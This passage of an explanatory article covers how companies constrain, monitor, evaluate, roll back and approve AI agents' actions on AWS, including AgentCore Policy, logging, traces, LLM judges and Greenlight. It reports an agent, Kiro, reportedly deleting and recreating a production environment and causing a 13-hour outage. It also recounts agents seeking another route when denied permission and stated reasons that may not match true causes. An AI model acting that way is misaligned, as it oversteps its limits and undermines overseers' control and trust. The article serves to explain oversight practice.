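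This assurance depends on the rule being written correctly, though. Cedar's analysis can find a rule that permits nothing because it requires a customer to be in both the gold and platinum tiers, when its writer meant either one. It can also show when a change that looks like a restriction actually permits more. In one AWS example, someone adds a condition to an exception in a discount rule. The exception then covers fewer orders, so the discount becomes available on an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old rule would have blocked. But the analysis can't detect that someone typed $10,000 instead of $1,000, because both are sensible limits.

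An exact rule can also fail because the information it checks is wrong. Another AWS example forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order, but it relies on the order date that the model enters in the tool call. If the model enters the wrong date, the Gateway may approve a refund it should have refused. The refund amount is safer to check, because the tool pays whatever amount the call contains. To make the 90-day rule reliable, the company could have the refund tool look up the date itself, or use a Dogwood rule to require that the date match an earlier lookup.

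The rules also apply only to calls that go through the Gateway. AWS describes the Gateway as a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent, which is true only if the agent has no other way to reach the tools. An agent that can run code and has a database password could change the database directly, so narrow access roles still matter. The NSA recommends isolating tools from the rest of the system and filtering outgoing connections, which also helps block such direct access.

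The NSA supports authorization checks on tools but is less confident about products that inspect MCP traffic for hidden instructions. In May 2026 it described these products as limited and still maturing, and advised caution in using them with sensitive data. AWS added Guardrails to Policy a month later, and the NSA's guidance does not assess AgentCore. The warning is therefore a reason to test the feature, but it does not show that the feature fails.

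Even a correct rule that covers every call will permit some bad decisions. An agent might misread a complaint and refund $40 to the right customer for a parcel that arrived undamaged. The amount, customer and order date are all valid, and the call doesn't show that the parcel was undamaged. A lower limit would make such mistakes cheaper, but people would have to handle more refunds.

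## How people monitor, approve and undo what agents do

An agent can follow every rule and still make a mistake, such as refunding $40 for a parcel that arrived undamaged. Somebody then has to notice the mistake, find out how it happened and correct it. Deo's most specific remark about controlling agents concerns this work. "We'll need agent evaluation, lineage tracing, rollback tools," he told SiliconANGLE in July 2025, calling them "the equivalent of Git history for autonomous workflows".

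Most software developers use Git to track changes to code. Each time a developer saves a set of changes, Git records what changed, who changed it and when, and links the new version to the previous one. If the software breaks, the team can search the history for the change that broke it and return to the version before it.

For an agent, lineage tracing would mean finding which email, document or instruction led to a refund, and rollback would mean restoring an earlier state. Evaluation means judging how well the agent acts. Git doesn't evaluate code itself, but developers commonly run automated tests on each new version.

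### What AWS records by default

In the same article, the reporter wrongly states that AWS logs every Bedrock prompt and response in CloudTrail, the AWS record of activity in a customer's account. CloudTrail records the call but not the text of the messages, as Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a set of study notes, explains. To keep the text, a customer has to turn on a separate feature called model invocation logging. A company that relied on the article could therefore lack the evidence it needed.

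| Record | Contents | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail, direct calls to a model | Who made the call, when, and to which model | Yes |
| CloudTrail, calls to a Bedrock agent | The same kind of details, for the agent | No |
| Model invocation logging | Full prompts and responses | No |

The customer has to configure the second kind of record, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*.

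With Bedrock's default settings, a company can show an auditor that someone called a model but not what the prompts contained, and turning on logging later won't recover them. Customers must enable logging separately in each region. It covers only calls through the bedrock-runtime entry point and misses those made with the Responses API on another, bedrock-mantle, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Messages over 100 KB need their own storage location, which matters for agents because their prompts grow with every turn of the loop.

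The reporter added that Deo conceded CloudTrail was only a start, and that part of the account is accurate.

### Tracing an action back to its source

AgentCore Observability collects traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent's inputs, decisions, tool calls and results. Each trace consists of timed entries called spans, with smaller spans nested inside larger ones. A trace of the $40 refund might have one span for the order lookup, one for the model call that produced the refund decision and one for the payment. An investigator can work back from the payment to the complaint.

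This covers much of what Deo wanted from lineage tracing. It would help with outages like one that Amazon attributed to an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki", according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. An ordinary change log would point to the engineer, but a trace that included the pages the agent had read would also point to the wiki, so Amazon could correct it before another agent used it.

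Investigators also need to know who was acting. Amazon gives each of its own agents a separate identity, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Investigators can therefore use its logs to distinguish what an agent did on an employee's behalf from what the employee did.

Traces are less reliable as an explanation of why an agent acted. In a post for public agencies, AWS writes that Observability follows each decision "through the full reasoning chain". But a model generates its stated reasons as text, and those reasons may not be what caused the action. An agent might write that it approved a refund because a photo showed damage, when it would have approved any complaint that threatened a bad review.

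A company can test whether a threat in a complaint influenced an agent's decision to grant a refund by removing the threat and running the agent again with the payment tool disconnected. It should run each version many times because an agent can act differently on identical input, unlike an old version of a file in Git, which is always the same. If the agent grants the refund in 45 of 50 runs with the threat and 20 of 50 without it, the threat influenced the decision, even if the agent's written reasoning never mentions it.

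### Scoring an agent's behavior

AWS added a preview of AgentCore Evaluations, along with Policy, at re:Invent in December 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Evaluations scores agents continuously, using evaluators that AWS supplies or customers write. In its training material, AWS recommends checking whether the agent did the task correctly, whether it took a sensible path and whether the whole system is healthy. An agent that issues the right refund after opening three unrelated customers' orders would do well on the first measure but should do badly on the second.

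One common method is to use a language model as a judge, which scores the record of what the agent did against written criteria. This costs far less than paying people to read every trace, but the judge can make the same mistakes as the agent. In An and colleagues' test, for example, the panel of judge models approved more wrong answers than the logical checks did. A judge also can't verify that a parcel was damaged if the only evidence in the trace is the customer's complaint.

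Even a fairly accurate judge raises many false alarms when serious mistakes are rare. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refunds and gets 1% of them wrong. A judge that catches 90% of the wrong refunds and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones will flag 585 refunds, of which 90 are wrong and 495 are correct. Only about 15% of the flagged refunds are real mistakes, and the judge misses 10 other wrong refunds. These rates are illustrative, so a company should measure its own judge's error rates before relying on its scores.

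This requires ground truth, meaning correct outcomes established independently. A retailer could inspect a sample of returned parcels and compare the results with both the agent's decisions and the judge's scores. AWS says that evaluation against ground truth can detect drift, a gradual change in an agent's accuracy, within days. That is plausible for an agent with many cases and quick feedback, but less so for mortgage lending, where a bad decision may take years to become apparent.

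### What a company can undo

AWS's published rollback guidance mostly covers restoring the agent. AWS tells teams to keep every version of an agent's prompts, its tool permissions and the thresholds at which it must hand a case to a person. It also tells them to mark the last configuration known to work well and automate a return to it within five minutes. AWS warns that a rollback procedure written six months ago and never run may not work. AgentCore can split traffic between versions, but teams have to build much of the rest themselves.

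AWS suggests sending 5–10% of traffic to a new version at first. This limits the damage from a bad version but makes its errors harder to spot. If a company handles 1,000 refunds a day, a new version given 5% of them would handle 350 a week. It would make three or four mistakes in that time at a 1% error rate and seven at 2%, and a difference that small could easily be luck.

Restoring an agent's old version stops further mistakes but doesn't fix the earlier ones. Many databases can return to an earlier state, but doing so also erases legitimate changes. If an agent corrupts 30 customer records at 2 p.m. and the team finds out at 5 p.m., restoring the whole database erases three hours of everyone's orders. It is usually better to restore the earlier data to a separate copy and use it to repair the 30 records, which the team can identify from the traces.

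Payments and emails are harder still to undo. The company can ask for a mistaken refund back, but the recipient may refuse or may have spent it. It can correct a mistaken email, but the recipient may already have acted on it. Programmers call such steps compensating actions because they offset the original without erasing it. As of December 2026, AWS doesn't appear to have released a general tool for them, and no tool could make them fully reliable, because they depend on people outside the company. Rollback therefore has the largest gap of the three items on Deo's list.

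A delay can help. If a company holds refunds for an hour before paying them, it can cancel a mistaken one without anyone's cooperation.

### Asking a person first

A company can require approval before an agent takes an action that nobody can reverse. Bedrock Agents, now closed to new customers, offers two ways to do this. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains both, using the example of an assistant that books employees' time off.

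The user confirmation feature lets the developer choose which functions need the user's approval. For example, an agent can look up an employee's leave balance without approval, but it pauses before booking leave. The application then shows the employee the proposed request to confirm or reject.

With return of control, the agent prepares the request but never carries it out. The application shows the request as a form that the employee can edit, for example to correct a start date that falls on a Sunday. The application then submits it. This takes more work to build, and it makes the company's leave system responsible for the final check. If the agent has checked a three-day request against a five-day balance and the employee changes it to 100 days, the agent doesn't check again, so the leave system has to reject the request.

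In AWS's example, the employee approves their own request. This catches misunderstandings, but an employee has little reason to reject a mistake in their favor. To prevent wrongful refunds, a company needs an approver who represents its interests. For newer agents, AWS suggests building such approvals into Step Functions, its service for running fixed workflows.

Approvers also get tired. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said in June 2026 that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start out doing a good job, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Lyons (2026), in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, reports that he compared them to emergency-room staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Brandwine gave no measurements for agents, and Amazon benefits if customers let agents work with less supervision.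 But his claim is plausible, because a reviewer who received the 585 flagged refunds above would find that about 85% were fine and might soon stop looking closely. Brandwine said companies should still use human approval, but "judiciously, where you absolutely need it".

Approval also takes time. If a person takes ten minutes to respond to each request, an agent that needs permission for all 20 steps of a task waits 200 minutes, while one that needs it only for the two steps that change data waits 20 minutes. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many users feel constant waiting defeats the purpose of automation.

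AWS's *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems* advises companies to start cautiously and remove each checkpoint when the data justify it. But if reviewers approve 99.9% of requests, the agent may be very reliable, or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. A company can find out which by adding a few obviously wrong requests and counting how many the reviewers approve.

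### The Kiro disruption

An AWS outage in December 2025 led to a dispute over an agent's permissions. Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to The Standard's summary of the report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. One of the Financial Times's sources said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

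Amazon confirmed the disruption but blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that it had received no customer inquiries about the disruption. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that AWS called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said Kiro by default requests authorization before acting.

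The two accounts of the Cost Explorer failure could both be true, since Kiro may have chosen to make the deletion and excessive access may have allowed it. Amazon's statement doesn't address what Kiro did, so the reports of the deletion and the 13-hour figure come from unnamed sources. It's unclear whether the engineers had turned off Kiro's authorization requests or approved the change without examining it.

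Amazon responded with safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. After later outages, it added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had initially cited such changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", although Amazon said only one incident involved AI.

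A second engineer who reviews an occasional risky change is less likely to tire than someone who approves every step, so these reviews need not conflict with Brandwine's doubts about human approval. Brandwine also described a failure much like the one reported at AWS. An agent asked to upgrade a database may keep trying to delete and recreate it, and if it lacks permission, it may look for another way. He said that explaining to the agent why the action is harmful had produced "dramatically better results", but The Next Web gives no figures. Amazon also sets fixed prohibitions and a maximum level of access for each agent, neither of which depends on persuading the model.

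### Greenlight

At re:Invent on December 1, 2026, AWS CEO Matt Garman said that a lack of trust was keeping customers from putting agents into production. He said that an agent with a 0.1% error rate per loop has about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 loops (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). Multiplying the success rates of the loops gives 0.999^1000 ≈ 37%, assuming that nothing repairs the errors. Garman's answer was AWS Greenlight, a preview service that checks agents' tool calls against a company's rules.

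Greenlight uses a language model to draft the rules from material such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks the rules for conflicts and for routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). AgentCore Gateway or an open-source sandbox enforces the approved rules.

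Greenlight enforces rules in a similar way to AgentCore Policy but does more analysis. Analyst Frank Dickson says in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that, before the rules take effect, Greenlight examines every order in which an agent could call its tools. It also looks for dangerous combinations of permissions, like those in the GitHub connection that the NSA described. AWS's earlier rules on sequences of actions lacked this kind of formal analysis.

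With Greenlight, people mainly approve rules instead of individual actions. AWS vice president Ruba Borno said it can "let your customers write agent rules in plain language and then enforce them" (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). Approving rules should mean fewer decisions and less fatigue, but a careless approval affects every later call the rule covers. Greenlight also proposes rule updates based on recent activity, and a team that receives many proposals could start approving them unread.

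Like AWS's other formal checks, the proofs are only as reliable as the rules they are based on, although Garman said there was "no chance of misinterpretation". Dickson noted that they also depend on tools reporting accurately, so they don't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, said that a finance department can set a refund limit, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers.

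One planned use is in mortgage lending, the field Deo drew on for his main example in 2025. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-audit technology, wants to check its agents against thousands of lending policies and record the reasons for every decision. Terrell Cassada, a LoanLogics executive, said that in this business "knowing a loan passed isn't enough". Greenlight's checks could help show which rules a decision satisfied, but not why the agent chose that decision over another the rules also allowed.
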